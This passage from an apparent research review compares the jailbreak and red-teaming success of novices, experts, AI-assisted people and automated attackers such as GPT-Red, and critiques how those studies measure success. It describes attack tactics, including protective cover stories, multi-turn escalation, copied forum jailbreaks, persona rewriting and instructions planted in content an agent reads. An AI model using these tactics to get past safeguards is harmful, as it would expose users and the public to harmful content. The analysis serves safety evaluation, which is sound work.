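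The paper calls the people in these exercises experts, but the wider pool of more than 350 testers included contract workers and Meta employees as well as specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and law, so some may have been non-experts at attacking AI. Meta used each round's attacks to train the next version, which on average rejected 90% of the prompts that had worked before. Testers therefore had to find new methods, and the fall in the violation rate shows how much harder this became for people who already knew the model's earlier weaknesses. A newcomer to the final version might have needed more or less time. The rate also counts every violation, so it doesn't show how long anyone took to get the first.

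The paid programme that Sharma and colleagues describe offers a comparison with mostly experienced red-teamers. It ran before the public test, on an earlier set of classifiers so strict that they would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. The organisers invited 405 of 800 applicants, partly for their red-teaming experience, but included some "motivated newcomers". About 183 people actively took part, averaging 26 hours each. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unrestricted model's.

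None of the 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak, which required answers to all ten questions. Individual violations were much more common. More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. The time to first violation can therefore depend heavily on the question, even with the same people and target. The researchers also think that many of the successes exploited the grading, for instance with answers that earned points by being very long.

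No 2026 system card, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests, appears to give lay people's hours or attempts per success. Published figures for effort against newer safeguards come from specialists. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, thank red-teamers supported by HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, along with British and American government institutes and the research group FAR.AI. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. The total combines all testers' hours, and the goal was to get all eight answers, so it doesn't establish a minimum time for a specialist, let alone a beginner, to get one forbidden answer.

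## How much the participant's skill matters

A fair test of skill gives beginners and experienced people the same request, target and rules. Most of the crowds and contests described so far mixed the two groups or recruited only one. Yu and colleagues (USENIX Security 2024) ran a controlled comparison using GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT, which was a deployed product at the time but is now long out of date.

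### Novices and experts against GPT-3.5

Yu and colleagues recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth, nearly two-thirds of them aged 18 to 25. The 46 "novices" had rated their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 5 out of 10, and the 46 "experts" from 6 to 10. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts and the other half could not use any AI, which made four groups of 23.

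The researchers explained what a jailbreak is but gave no examples. All participants then tried to get GPT-3.5 to help with a believable fake news story, in as much detail as possible. They had to start a new conversation for each query, but they could make as many attempts as they liked and leave at any point. Each received a $15 gift card.

Annotators scored a refusal 0, an uninformative reply that stopped short of refusing 1, a general answer 2 and a detailed answer 3. Each participant's "maximum gain" is the highest score among the replies they received, and their "accumulated success" is the sum of the scores. A participant who is refused once, gets a detailed answer on the second attempt and then stops scores 3 on both measures. A participant who gets twelve uninformative replies has a maximum gain of 1 but an accumulated success of 12.

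Experts reached a best score of 2 or 3 more often, and their summed scores were generally higher. Some novices got only refusals, but many others succeeded, and the paper's abstract stresses that users often succeeded regardless of expertise. The two findings are compatible because experience can improve the odds of success without being necessary.

The size of the experts' advantage is hard to judge because the paper shows the scores as charts, and its text gives neither a success rate for each group nor a significance test of the difference. With 46 people in each group, two success rates near 50% would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 23 in each group, they would have to differ by about 29 points.

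The summed score is the weaker evidence, because it rewards persistence. With no stopping rule, experts could have higher totals simply because they enjoyed the work and stayed longer. (Totals from paid crowds have a similar problem, since a few workers make most of the attacks.)

The self-ratings are also rough. Few participants rated themselves 8 or higher, and many of the "experts" may never have trained or practised. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could be biased. Errors in sorting people would probably make the measured difference smaller than the real one, so people who attack models every week could still have a large advantage.

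The choice of request may matter most. In a separate part of the paper, the researchers tested jailbreak prompts from online forums on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. Depending on the type of prompt, the models failed to refuse 31% to 40% of requests for misinformation, 17% to 27% of requests for harmful instructions and 4% to 16% of requests for explicit content. A fake news story falls in the category these models refused least often, so novices who could get one might have done much worse with a request for malware or a weapon.

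### What the two groups tried

The groups differed most clearly in how they started. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking for the fake news story outright, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. That gap of 61 percentage points is far too large to be chance, so the self-ratings reflected real differences in familiarity with ChatGPT. Every outright request failed. Next, 21 novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and these also failed.

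Knowing what not to try helped little under the study's rules, because asking outright wastes only one attempt and participants had no limit. They made at least 766 failed attempts, or more than eight each on average. This knowledge would help much more in a test with only three attempts per person.

Experts mostly imitated jailbreaks that were already circulating, often using the same keywords and character names. The preprint reports 41 imitators, or 95.3% of the expert groups, but 41 out of 46 is 89.1%. The printed percentage would be right for 41 out of 43, so three experts may have been missing from this part of the analysis, or the figure may be a mistake. The preprint also describes the 21 novices who made small changes as a majority, although they are 46% of all novices. They would be a majority of the 39 who had asked outright. Neither discrepancy changes the overall finding.

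After their first requests failed, novices came up with more varied ideas than the experts did. Yu and colleagues suggest that people who had seen fewer jailbreaks were less inclined to copy them. One new approach presented the fake story as a way to protect someone from harm, and everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer. The paper doesn't report how many people used the approach, and one success in any number of attempts was enough, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Still, it fits with Penn State's Bias-a-Thon, where entrants found recurring biases with ordinary questions.

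The novices may have been more useful to developers, who have probably already seen the public prompts that experts copied. A novice who has never visited a jailbreak forum may try something that isn't on any list. This is a reason to recruit novices when the aim is to find new faults, even if they succeed less often.

### Whether ChatGPT's help made a difference

Yu and colleagues compared the best scores of the 46 people who had ChatGPT's help with those of the 46 who didn't. They used a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. In their preprint, they report t = −1.4373 and p = 0.1159. Because p was above their threshold of 0.1, they concluded that the difference was not statistically significant.

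These two numbers are inconsistent. For 92 people, a t of −1.4373 gives a p of about 0.154 in a two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction, and about 0.077 in a one-sided test of whether help raised the scores. A larger sample wouldn't explain the mismatch, because the two-sided p can't fall below 0.15 at this value of t.

The stated hypothesis was that the two averages were equal, which calls for the two-sided test, so the conclusion still holds after the correction. But it is fragile, because a researcher who had planned to test only whether help raises scores would have found a significant result at the same threshold.

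The preprint also wrongly defines p as the probability that there is no real difference. It is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were none, and a p above the threshold doesn't show that help was useless. The reported t corresponds to a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. The minus sign probably means that people with help did better, since the preprint names the group without help first. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 standard deviations in favour of help to about 0.1 against it. If help made a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, a study of this size would detect it only about four times in ten.

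Comparing only the best scores may have hidden a benefit. Someone who can get a detailed story without help can already reach the top score, but help might still get them there in three attempts instead of ten. The researchers recorded the time of every prompt, so they could have compared how quickly the groups succeeded, but the paper doesn't report this. The test also pools novices with experts, so it can't show whether help matters more to beginners.

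Participants needed some judgement to use ChatGPT's help well. Nine of the 46 asked it to write the whole jailbreak, and it refused because it had the same restrictions as the target. Participants did better when they asked for narrower help, such as a cover story or more innocent wording. Yu and colleagues observe that using ChatGPT's help tended to require more knowledge than working alone.

The researchers then gave 766 failed prompts to a program that ran without a human. One language model rewrote each prompt and another rated the target's reply, for up to 100 rounds. The program turned 729 (95%) into successes. The paper gives no comparison with simply resubmitting the original prompts 100 times, so some of those successes may be due to chance. The 37 that never worked were mostly short requests from the stage when people were asking outright.

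### Subject knowledge

Two medical exercises relied less on skill at getting past refusals than on knowledge of the subject.

Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought together 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical professionals. Every team had at least one doctor and one computing specialist. The organisers asked for prompts based on realistic medical situations and ruled out hostile commands that no doctor would type, such as an instruction to be racist.

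The teams wrote 376 prompts. The researchers ran them on three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 and later on GPT-4o, partly through the ChatGPT interface and partly through OpenAI's API. Six medical students reviewed the replies, with two judging each reply and a third settling disagreements. They found 303 of the 1,504 replies (20.1%) inappropriate because they were unsafe, inaccurate or biased, or revealed private information. At least one version gave an inappropriate reply to 178 of the 376 prompts (47%).

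The teams weren't trying to overcome refusals, so neither figure is a jailbreak rate. Doctors would ask most of these questions in good faith, and the hard part was often noticing that the answer was wrong. In one reply, GPT-4 ruled out a type of heart attack because the patient's heart tracing lacked the usual sign, but a reviewer pointed out that the sign may appear only on a later tracing. Another reply cited three real research papers for its advice, but none of them supported it. A layperson would probably have accepted both answers, and the attempts would have been counted as failures.

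Subject knowledge also helped people decide which prompts to try. The models answered no when asked whether it was acceptable to leave a patient's health information in a public place. But GPT-4 complied when a prompt asked for a letter telling a patient he had brain cancer, to be left in the lobby of his workplace. Writing that prompt required some knowledge of medical privacy more than experience with jailbreaking.

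Chang and colleagues observed that clinicians contributed relevant and ethically difficult cases, while technical participants knew prompting methods that tested the models' limits. This impression sounds right, but every team had both kinds of people, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar workshop from August 2024. The 46 participants, 18 of whom had a clinical background, worked in 12 groups for about two hours. They could choose from four models, all now dated: GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 in their makers' own chat interfaces, and two open models on a portal built for the workshop. The organisers assumed no experience with language models and began with a short warm-up.

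The groups reported 32 prompts that produced potentially harmful answers, or a little over one per group per hour. The workshop recorded only failures, so the success rate is unknown. One group asked GPT-4o for surgical options for a woman with severe knee pain, and it proposed replacing the knee. The clinicians thought her symptoms pointed to sciatica or another condition that a new knee wouldn't fix. The prompt had told the model that it was a knee and hip surgeon, which may have steered it towards surgery.

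Two to four months later, the researchers repeated the prompts. The same fault appeared again in 27 of 37 tests on the model that had originally failed, and in 62 of 103 tests on other models. Many of the faults that expert participants found could therefore be reproduced and were not limited to one model.

Neither exercise tried to separate subject knowledge from skill at attacking models. To do that, researchers would need both clinicians and laypeople, some in each group with red-teaming practice and some without, to work on the same medical tasks. Someone other than the participants would also have to judge every reply, including those a participant thought were fine.

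### Practised attackers

Practised attackers can also lack subject knowledge. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a study by the data company Scale AI, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers, the vast majority of whom had tested at least three leading language models before their release. The red-teamers attacked four versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, each with a different method for making it refuse harmful requests. Three were research models, and the fourth, Cygnet, was a company's closed version available to testers through an API. None had additional filters.

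The goals were 240 harmful behaviours from a standard test set. Up to three people could try each one, working separately for at most 30 minutes each. A human reviewer and then a language model had to confirm every success.

| Defence | Behaviours that people elicited | Behaviours that any of six automated attacks elicited | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 minutes |
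| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | Not tested | 16.5 minutes |

The red-teamers easily beat the automated attacks, but they could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks had only one message per attempt. The study had no novices, so it doesn't show how much of this success came from experience. These percentages aren't comparable to the 36.2% of tasks that OpenAI's remote workers won against GPT-5-Mini, because the targets and goals were different and up to three people could work on one behaviour in this study. The average times exclude everyone who failed.

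About 92% of the successes took more than one turn of conversation. Yu and colleagues made people start afresh with every query, so participants could not lead a model gradually from harmless questions to a forbidden one. If experts' advantage over novices lies mainly in managing a long conversation, that study would have missed most of it. However, one participant suggested the gradual approach afterwards, and when the researchers briefly tried it themselves, the model stopped cooperating halfway.

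Several of the Scale AI testers said that with practice they learned how each model tended to refuse and changed their methods to suit. One had relied heavily on a particular trick against Cygnet, found that it almost never worked on LAT, and then discovered another that did. The testers also kept trying direct requests, which were among the methods that succeeded against all four defences. Most of the experts in Yu and colleagues' study skipped that step, so they might have missed an easy success on another model.

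These testers had much more trouble with biology. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues asked them to recover answers to 43 biosecurity questions from a model that had undergone "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove dangerous knowledge instead of just teaching the model to refuse. The testers had no technical experience in biosecurity. They struggled to finish within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the limit and ended the experiment after a total of 240 hours of work, or about five and a half hours per question. Successful attempts took 20.5 minutes on average, and the success rate was lower than for any defence in the table.

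The researchers suspect that attackers need subject expertise to recover such technical material. That is plausible, but the experiment changed several things at once. The questions were harder, the defence worked differently, and the model may no longer have known some of the answers. Testing biologists on the same model would have shown how much the lack of subject knowledge mattered.

*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is based on interviews with 28 people who attack language models. It uses grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from their data instead of testing an existing one. Interviews can show how experienced people work, but not how much their experience helps. Measuring that would require a count of failed attempts and a comparison group of beginners.

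### What people try outside studies

Study participants attempt jailbreaks because researchers ask them to, so records of real use are a better guide to what people do unprompted. These records suggest that most jailbreaks are not very elaborate. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations on a broad set of complexity measures and found no significant difference. With newer models, the assistants' replies became less toxic, while users' attempts stayed about the same.

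The researchers conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity, perhaps because of the limits of human language or thinking. Simpler explanations are that people may not bother to write complicated prompts when plain ones often work, or may give up after a few refusals. Complexity also doesn't seem to help much. When Yu and colleagues tested forum prompts, longer ones did somewhat better, but the correlation was only about 0.21, so length accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in success.

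If people keep trying the same things while models improve, beginners should succeed less often today than they did against GPT-3.5, and experience may matter more. This is a guess, because nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of beginners and experts on a current model.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports that real users' jailbreaks contained a wider variety of tactics than well-known collections of jailbreak templates, and more tactics per prompt than several automated methods produced. This need not contradict the finding about complexity, because a simply written prompt can contain many tactics. Three plain sentences can combine a false purpose, a joke and a disclaimer. The complexity finding also came from comparing jailbreaks with ordinary chats, whereas *WildTeaming at Scale* compared them with machine-written attacks.

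How often ordinary users attempt jailbreaks is much less clear. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that of 7,308 accounts that shared prompts on forums, websites and chat servers, 803 (11%) had posted a jailbreak. People who publish prompts are an unusual group, so this figure can't be used to estimate the share of chatbot users who try to break the rules. Someone who copies a jailbreak and never posts one doesn't appear in the data.

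Of those 803 accounts, 632 posted a jailbreak only once, which the researchers take as a sign that amateurs do most of the sharing. That may be true, but a person could practise for months and post a single prompt. Another 28 accounts kept collecting jailbreaks for more than 100 days and spread about nine each. A beginner who finds one of those prompts can use it without the skill to write it.

Conversation logs from a general-purpose chatbot would give a better estimate if researchers sampled from all conversations, not just those flagged by a filter. They would also need a reliable way to recognise jailbreaks. The protective excuses that worked so well for novices would be easy to miss, because some people who give them are telling the truth.

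## Whether examples, tools and AI assistants help

People with no practice at attacking chat models can get help from examples, other people or software. Each of five kinds of support could raise their success rate or save them time, but could also narrow the range of attacks they try.

| Support | How it could raise success | How it could save time | How it could narrow the search |
|---|---|---|---|
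| Worked examples | People learn what sort of approach gets past a refusal | They skip requests that usually fail | They write variations on the example |
| Prompts copied from others | The attack has already worked for someone | Nobody has to write it | Everyone tests the same known weakness |
| Live feedback on success | People find out which changes helped | They drop dead ends sooner | They stick with the first thing that scores |
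| An AI that helps write prompts | It offers ideas and wording the person lacks | It drafts many versions quickly | Its suggestions resemble each other |
| An AI that attacks under supervision | It makes far more attempts | The person only reviews results | It pursues only the goals the person set |

A good test would give one kind of support to only half of a group of beginners and count every attempt. Yu and colleagues came closest to this when they let half of their participants use ChatGPT, which made no statistically significant difference to best scores. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on the other four kinds of support, so the evidence about them comes from contests, user logs and tests in which one AI model attacks another.

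### Examples, copied prompts and live feedback

Organisers who provide examples usually give them to everyone. All of Ganguli and colleagues' workers saw sample topics, so there was no comparison group without them. In the KAIST exercise by Kim and colleagues (2026), the strategy card was meant for people who were already stuck, so comparing those who used it with those who didn't would be misleading. Feffer and colleagues reused the KAIST instructions in simulations, where instructions containing examples were associated with higher success, but the attackers were AI models.

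A copied strategy can work against many targets. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran on AI agents, some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several companies' models. Contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which the researchers say may have made attacks look more transferable than they are. The researchers removed exact duplicates aimed at the same model and scenario but counted a copy with one changed word as new, so the 8,648 successes probably represent far fewer ideas.

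The same contestants also had live feedback from the agent's responses. The success rate stayed roughly constant throughout the contest for every model, though it should have risen if feedback and copying had made contestants steadily better. Feedback could still have helped if people beat the easy scenarios early and spent the later days on hard ones.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, ran a cleaner test of feedback with an AI attacker. They gave a language model the instruction conflicts from *IH-Challenge* and let it attack a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The attacker made either a number of independent tries or the same number in sequence, seeing the result of each before writing the next. The sequential attacker succeeded on more tasks, and its lead grew with the number of tries. Its software also let it write and run code, so feedback may not account for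 the whole gain. People might gain less from feedback than a model that can reread hundreds of failures, or they might gain more by guessing why an attempt failed.

### AI that helps people write prompts

*PersonaTeaming* (2025) introduced an automated method in which a language model rewrites a prompt as if a particular kind of person had written it. In a 2026 paper with the same short title, Deng, Jha and colleagues turned the method into a tool and watched 11 people use it. All 11 evaluated or red-teamed generative AI in industry, so the study did not test non-experts.

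Each participant spent about 10 minutes rewriting three prompts by hand, then about 10 minutes using a tool that rewrote prompts to fit a chosen risk category and attack style. In the last session, which took about 30 minutes, they described a persona, received prompts written in its voice and edited them with further suggestions from the AI.

Deng and colleagues conclude that interacting with automated methods led to more effective red-teaming overall. The design can't establish this, because everyone did the sessions in the same order. The researchers acknowledge that participants entered the persona session with ideas from the earlier ones, and that practice would have improved later results while tiredness would have worsened them. Participants also had three times as long to succeed in the persona session as in the unaided one.

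It isn't clear that the tool saved time either. Participants made an average of 4.5 edits by hand in the 10-minute unaided session and 5.8 in the 30-minute persona session, which is less than half as many per minute. Some of the difference is because they also spent time writing personas, about four each.

People who edited the AI's prompts more had more successes (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship), while people who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues suggest that refining prompts is more productive than inventing personas. A simpler explanation is that each edited prompt is another chance to succeed, while writing a persona uses up time. The researchers also chose to report only the relationship that was robust in their data, and the strongest of several correlations among 11 people is likely to be exaggerated.

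The counts also appear inconsistent. Deng and colleagues cite one participant as an example of someone who wrote many personas and had no successes, but elsewhere they report a successful jailbreak by the same participant. The two passages may use different counts, but with so few people, a single correction could noticeably change the correlation. Deng and colleagues reasonably call their quantitative results hypotheses for later studies to confirm.

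The interviews are more informative about variety. Prompts generated from their own personas surprised all the participants, who said they would not have thought of those directions. Several used a suggestion as a starting point for something the AI had not proposed. One said that seeing a prompt rewritten in a named style helped them understand how to write in that style, which is slight evidence that worked examples help. Ten of the 11 wrote personas about themselves at some point, and people writing in the first person were more reluctant to push towards harmful content than people writing about an invented character. Deng and colleagues didn't measure whether the participants' own prompts became more varied.

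They did measure variety in a separate test without participants, using a score that is higher when prompts share fewer words. GPT-4o rewrote up to 150 harmful requests, with or without a persona. It also judged the replies from six bare models, including itself and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Persona | Attack success rate | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Expert: political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
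| Expert: historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Ordinary user: stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Ordinary user: yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Experts generated to suit each prompt | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users generated to suit each prompt | 16.0% | 0.670 |

A fixed expert persona made the prompts more successful but also more alike. Generating a new expert persona to suit each prompt kept most of the gain without losing variety. A person who relies on one way of using an assistant might face the same trade-off.

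The rows for ordinary users don't measure how often ordinary users succeed, because GPT-4o wrote all the prompts and the "mother" is a paragraph of description. One participant in the user study said that most of the generated prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than members of it.

### Expanding prompts that people have already written

An AI can also write new attack prompts based on ones that people have already written. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) started with 1,000 prompts from an international contest in which people tried to get harmful pictures from image generators with innocent-looking requests. Four language models rewrote each prompt using seven strategies that the researchers drew from contestants' notes. The researchers ran the resulting 27,650 new prompts on DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, all of which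 are now dated.

Three automatic classifiers then looked for unsafe images:

| Classifier | Flagged images from the human prompts | Flagged images from the expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, which detects nudity | 41.1% | 30.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | 15.4% | 36.3% |
| Q16, which covers violence and hate as well | 18.4% | 11.7% |

Quaye and colleagues describe the success rates as comparable on average. The simple averages are close, at 25% and 26%, but they combine two falls and one large rise. The samples also differ, because the human-prompt column covers images that contestants submitted to the contest, while the expanded-prompt column covers newly generated images that nobody had selected. The contestants' images should therefore have been more likely to be flagged, but the classifiers flagged only a minority of them. This suggests that these classifiers miss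 much of what people consider harmful.

The expansion added variety. The human prompts named 58 different places and the expanded set named 535. Some of that increase was inevitable, because the expanded set was nearly 28 times larger and one of the seven strategies was to swap in other places. Quaye and colleagues also report that entropy, which accounts for how evenly the names are spread, rose from 5.28 to 7.48. That is equivalent to going from about 39 equally common names to about 179, so the added variety didn't come only from rarely named places.

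Language models named 186 places when given only the human prompts and 130 when given only the strategies. With strategies alone, 51% of the images triggered NudeNet but only 1.5% triggered Stable Diffusion's filter, which Quaye and colleagues interpret as evidence of narrow attacks. Human prompts may help an AI avoid such narrowness, though the researchers warn that expanding them can also repeat the biases of the people who wrote them.

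The computing took about 12 hours, while collecting the original prompts took months, so the tool saves time for a developer who already has crowdsourced prompts. But this doesn't show that an assistant would help an individual, because nobody used the tool to pursue their own goal.

### Automation on Crucible

The closest thing to a large comparison of people with and without automation is Mulla and colleagues' analysis of logs from Crucible, the practice site run by their company, Dreadnode. Users could attack the site's models, all now dated, by typing into a chat window or by writing a program to send prompts. Some programs only worked through prompt variations, so the automated attacks did not always involve an AI. People still chose the approach and could step in.

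Mulla and colleagues counted whether each user eventually solved each challenge they tried:

| Approach | User and challenge pairs | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| By hand and automated | 187 | 63.1% |
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |

The two automated groups together solved 69.5%, about 22 percentage points more than people working by hand, but they also made more attempts per session. The paper reports an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The automated average can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because it would imply about 410,000 attempts, and the logs contain only 214,271. If the manual average is correct, the automated sessions averaged at most about 72 attempts, roughly nine times as many as the manual sessions.

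The way sessions were sorted added to the imbalance. The researchers first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual, so someone who typed three prompts and left would count as a manual failure. Users also chose their own approach, and those who can write an attack program are probably more skilled and determined than those who can't.

Other biases make automation look worse. Mulla and colleagues point out that people don't write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so automation was more common on hard challenges. This also helps explain why, among users who succeeded, the median time was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. On most individual challenges, automation still had the higher success rate, but the samples were often tiny. On the most popular challenge, about 2% of users automated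 anything, and they succeeded slightly less often than the others (27% against 33%).

In the table, the success rate was 63.1% when people combined manual work with a program and 76.9% when they used a program alone. People who combined the two may have turned to a program only after failing by hand, which would leave that group with the harder cases, so the difference doesn't show that human involvement lowered the success rate. Mulla and colleagues sensibly recommend that people find promising ideas and use programs to explore the variations, but their data don't test this advice.

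*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) also argues that automation should complement human judgement, because badly designed tools can limit what people contribute. For example, a tool may narrow the search before a person sees any results. OpenAI's older post *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reports that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that failed.

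### GPT-Red against human contestants

In July 2026, OpenAI reported a much larger gap between people and an automated attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI built it by training GPT-5.5 to attack a varied group of models while those models learned to resist it. The training used about as much compute as the equivalent stage for one of OpenAI's production models.

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' contest, in which the attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The target was GPT-5.1 acting as an agent in simulated settings. GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026).

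It is unclear what the 13% measures. The announcement describes both figures as shares of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues call the measure an average attack success rate. If 13% were the share of scenarios that at least one contestant beat, it would be surprisingly low, because Dziemian and colleagues assembled 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, taking no more than nine for each combination of model and scenario. Contestants must therefore have succeeded on at least 298 of the 533 combinations, or 56%. GPT-5.1 may have been far harder to attack than the other models, but the 13% is more probably an average over individual human attacks. In that case, it describes a typical contestant's attack rather than the best that the contestants could do collectively.

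OpenAI doesn't report giving GPT-Red and the human contestants equal attempts. GPT-Red could test drafts on the target and submit only its final version. Contestants could also test drafts, and made about four tries for every attack they submitted. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the human average with a single attack it couldn't test first. It did better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Unequal attempts therefore can't fully explain GPT-Red's advantage over the contestants.

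GPT-Red also had better preparation. It had trained against OpenAI's earlier models, although on different scenarios, and during training it often received the probabilities that the target assigned to each piece of text. The contestants didn't know which model they were attacking because the organisers hid the names. Their experience varied, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, so the human figure doesn't describe either beginners or experts.

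Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general, since people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it didn't consider. The contest couldn't measure that ability because the organisers supplied every scenario and goal. In the Scale AI study, by contrast, experienced testers outperformed older automated attacks.

The 84% figure no longer describes OpenAI's models. In the same kind of scenario, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, and none of the human attacks from the contest worked on GPT-5.6 when OpenAI reran them. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the model's resistance to them is unsurprising, and an attacker using different methods might do better.

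### Why an automated rate doesn't describe a person with an assistant

Lay people can't use GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps separate from the models it releases. The assistants they can use may refuse to help, as ChatGPT sometimes did in Yu and colleagues' study. People then have to hide their aim from both the assistant and the target model.

The number of attempts matters even if the assistant cooperates fully. Suppose an automated attacker succeeds on 80% of tasks within 500 attempts, and every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which works out to about 0.32%. A person who pastes in 20 of the attacker's prompts and then gives up would succeed on about 6% of tasks. A deployed product might also limit how fast people can send messages.

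People also affect the result by choosing the goal, deciding which suggestions to use and having to notice when a reply is a violation. A person might reject the assistant's best idea because it looks silly, or improve a weak one by adding a detail from their own life. The success rate of a person and an assistant together could therefore be higher or lower than the automated rate.

The task matters too. GPT-Red's 84% is for hijacking an AI agent through material the agent reads, whereas most of the lay participants described so far typed directly to a chatbot. OpenAI's researchers say GPT-Red has had less training in long conversations and in getting models to produce forbidden content.

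To measure an assistant's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign beginners to work with or without one, against the same current target and with the same time limit. A third condition, in which the AI works alone with as many attempts as people typically make, would show what the person adds. If 36% of people succeeded without help and 50% with it, the study would need about 190 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

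## Why success rates from different studies are hard to compare

In *IH-Challenge*, remote workers won 36.2% of their tasks against GPT-5-Mini. At DEF CON 2023, contestants had an accepted result in 15.5% of their conversations. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the newer model was easier to break or that remote workers are better attackers than hackers.

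### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the problem by analogy with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Those rates are facts about the patients in the trial, but they are only evidence that the new treatment is better for other patients too. If the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three, the comparison would be meaningless, however many patients they enrolled.

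A red-teaming success rate estimates a quantity beyond the sessions that produced it. Chouldechova and colleagues define this quantity, the estimand, by three choices. The success criteria determine which replies count as violations. The goals are the requests that attackers pursue and how often each comes up. The conditions are everything else that affects the outcome, such as time, tools, access to the target and, when the attackers are people, who they are. The estimand also depends on whether researchers count success per attempt, per task or per person.

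Comparing two success rates is sound if it meets two conditions. The quantities the studies are trying to estimate must make sense to compare, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Each rate must also measure its intended quantity accurately, which they call measurement validity. A comparison can meet either condition without meeting the other.

These requirements apply only to comparisons. One working jailbreak still proves that a fault exists, however the tester found it.

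### Three results that cannot be ranked

The results from DEF CON 2023, *IH-Challenge* and the user study by Yu and colleagues differ on almost every choice that defines an estimand.

| | DEF CON 2023 | *IH-Challenge* | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 15.5% of conversations | 36.2% of tasks | Scores from 0 to 3 |
| Goal | Contestants choose from 21 tasks | Organisers assign a conflict between instructions | Everyone asks for a fake news story |
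| Success | Graders accept a conversation that the contestant submits | A program detects a broken instruction | Annotators score how detailed the reply is |
| Target | Eight models from 2023 or earlier | GPT-5-Mini without filters | GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT |
| Effort | 50 minutes in total | About 33 attempts per task on average | As many attempts as people like |

The three studies define success differently. A DEF CON contestant could succeed by getting a model to make an arithmetic error, which would not count as a success in the other two studies. The DEF CON success rate of 15.5% is also an average across models from eight suppliers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

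Converting the figures to the same unit makes them look more comparable than they are. DEF CON contestants had about 3.3 accepted results per 100 prompts, and the remote workers had 1.5 successes per 100 attempts against GPT-5-Mini. The two groups had different goals, judges and targets.

The results also have different validity problems. A DEF CON contestant who got a violation without noticing it, or ran out of time to submit it, counted as a failure. The 15.5% therefore depends on both how often people produced violations and how well they recognised them. The program that judged *IH-Challenge* makes few mistakes of this kind, but it applies a narrow rule. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers could define a harmful reply as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly, without learning anything about safety. Leaked PINs are far more sensible to count,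 but they are still weak evidence about other kinds of violation.

The success rate calculated from Yu and colleagues' scores depends on whether a general answer, which scores 2, counts as a success. Each person's best score also depends on how many attempts they chose to make.

Ambiguous replies cause the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* classed 52 of 82 attempts as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attempts count as failures, 76% if they are excluded and 80% if they count as successes.

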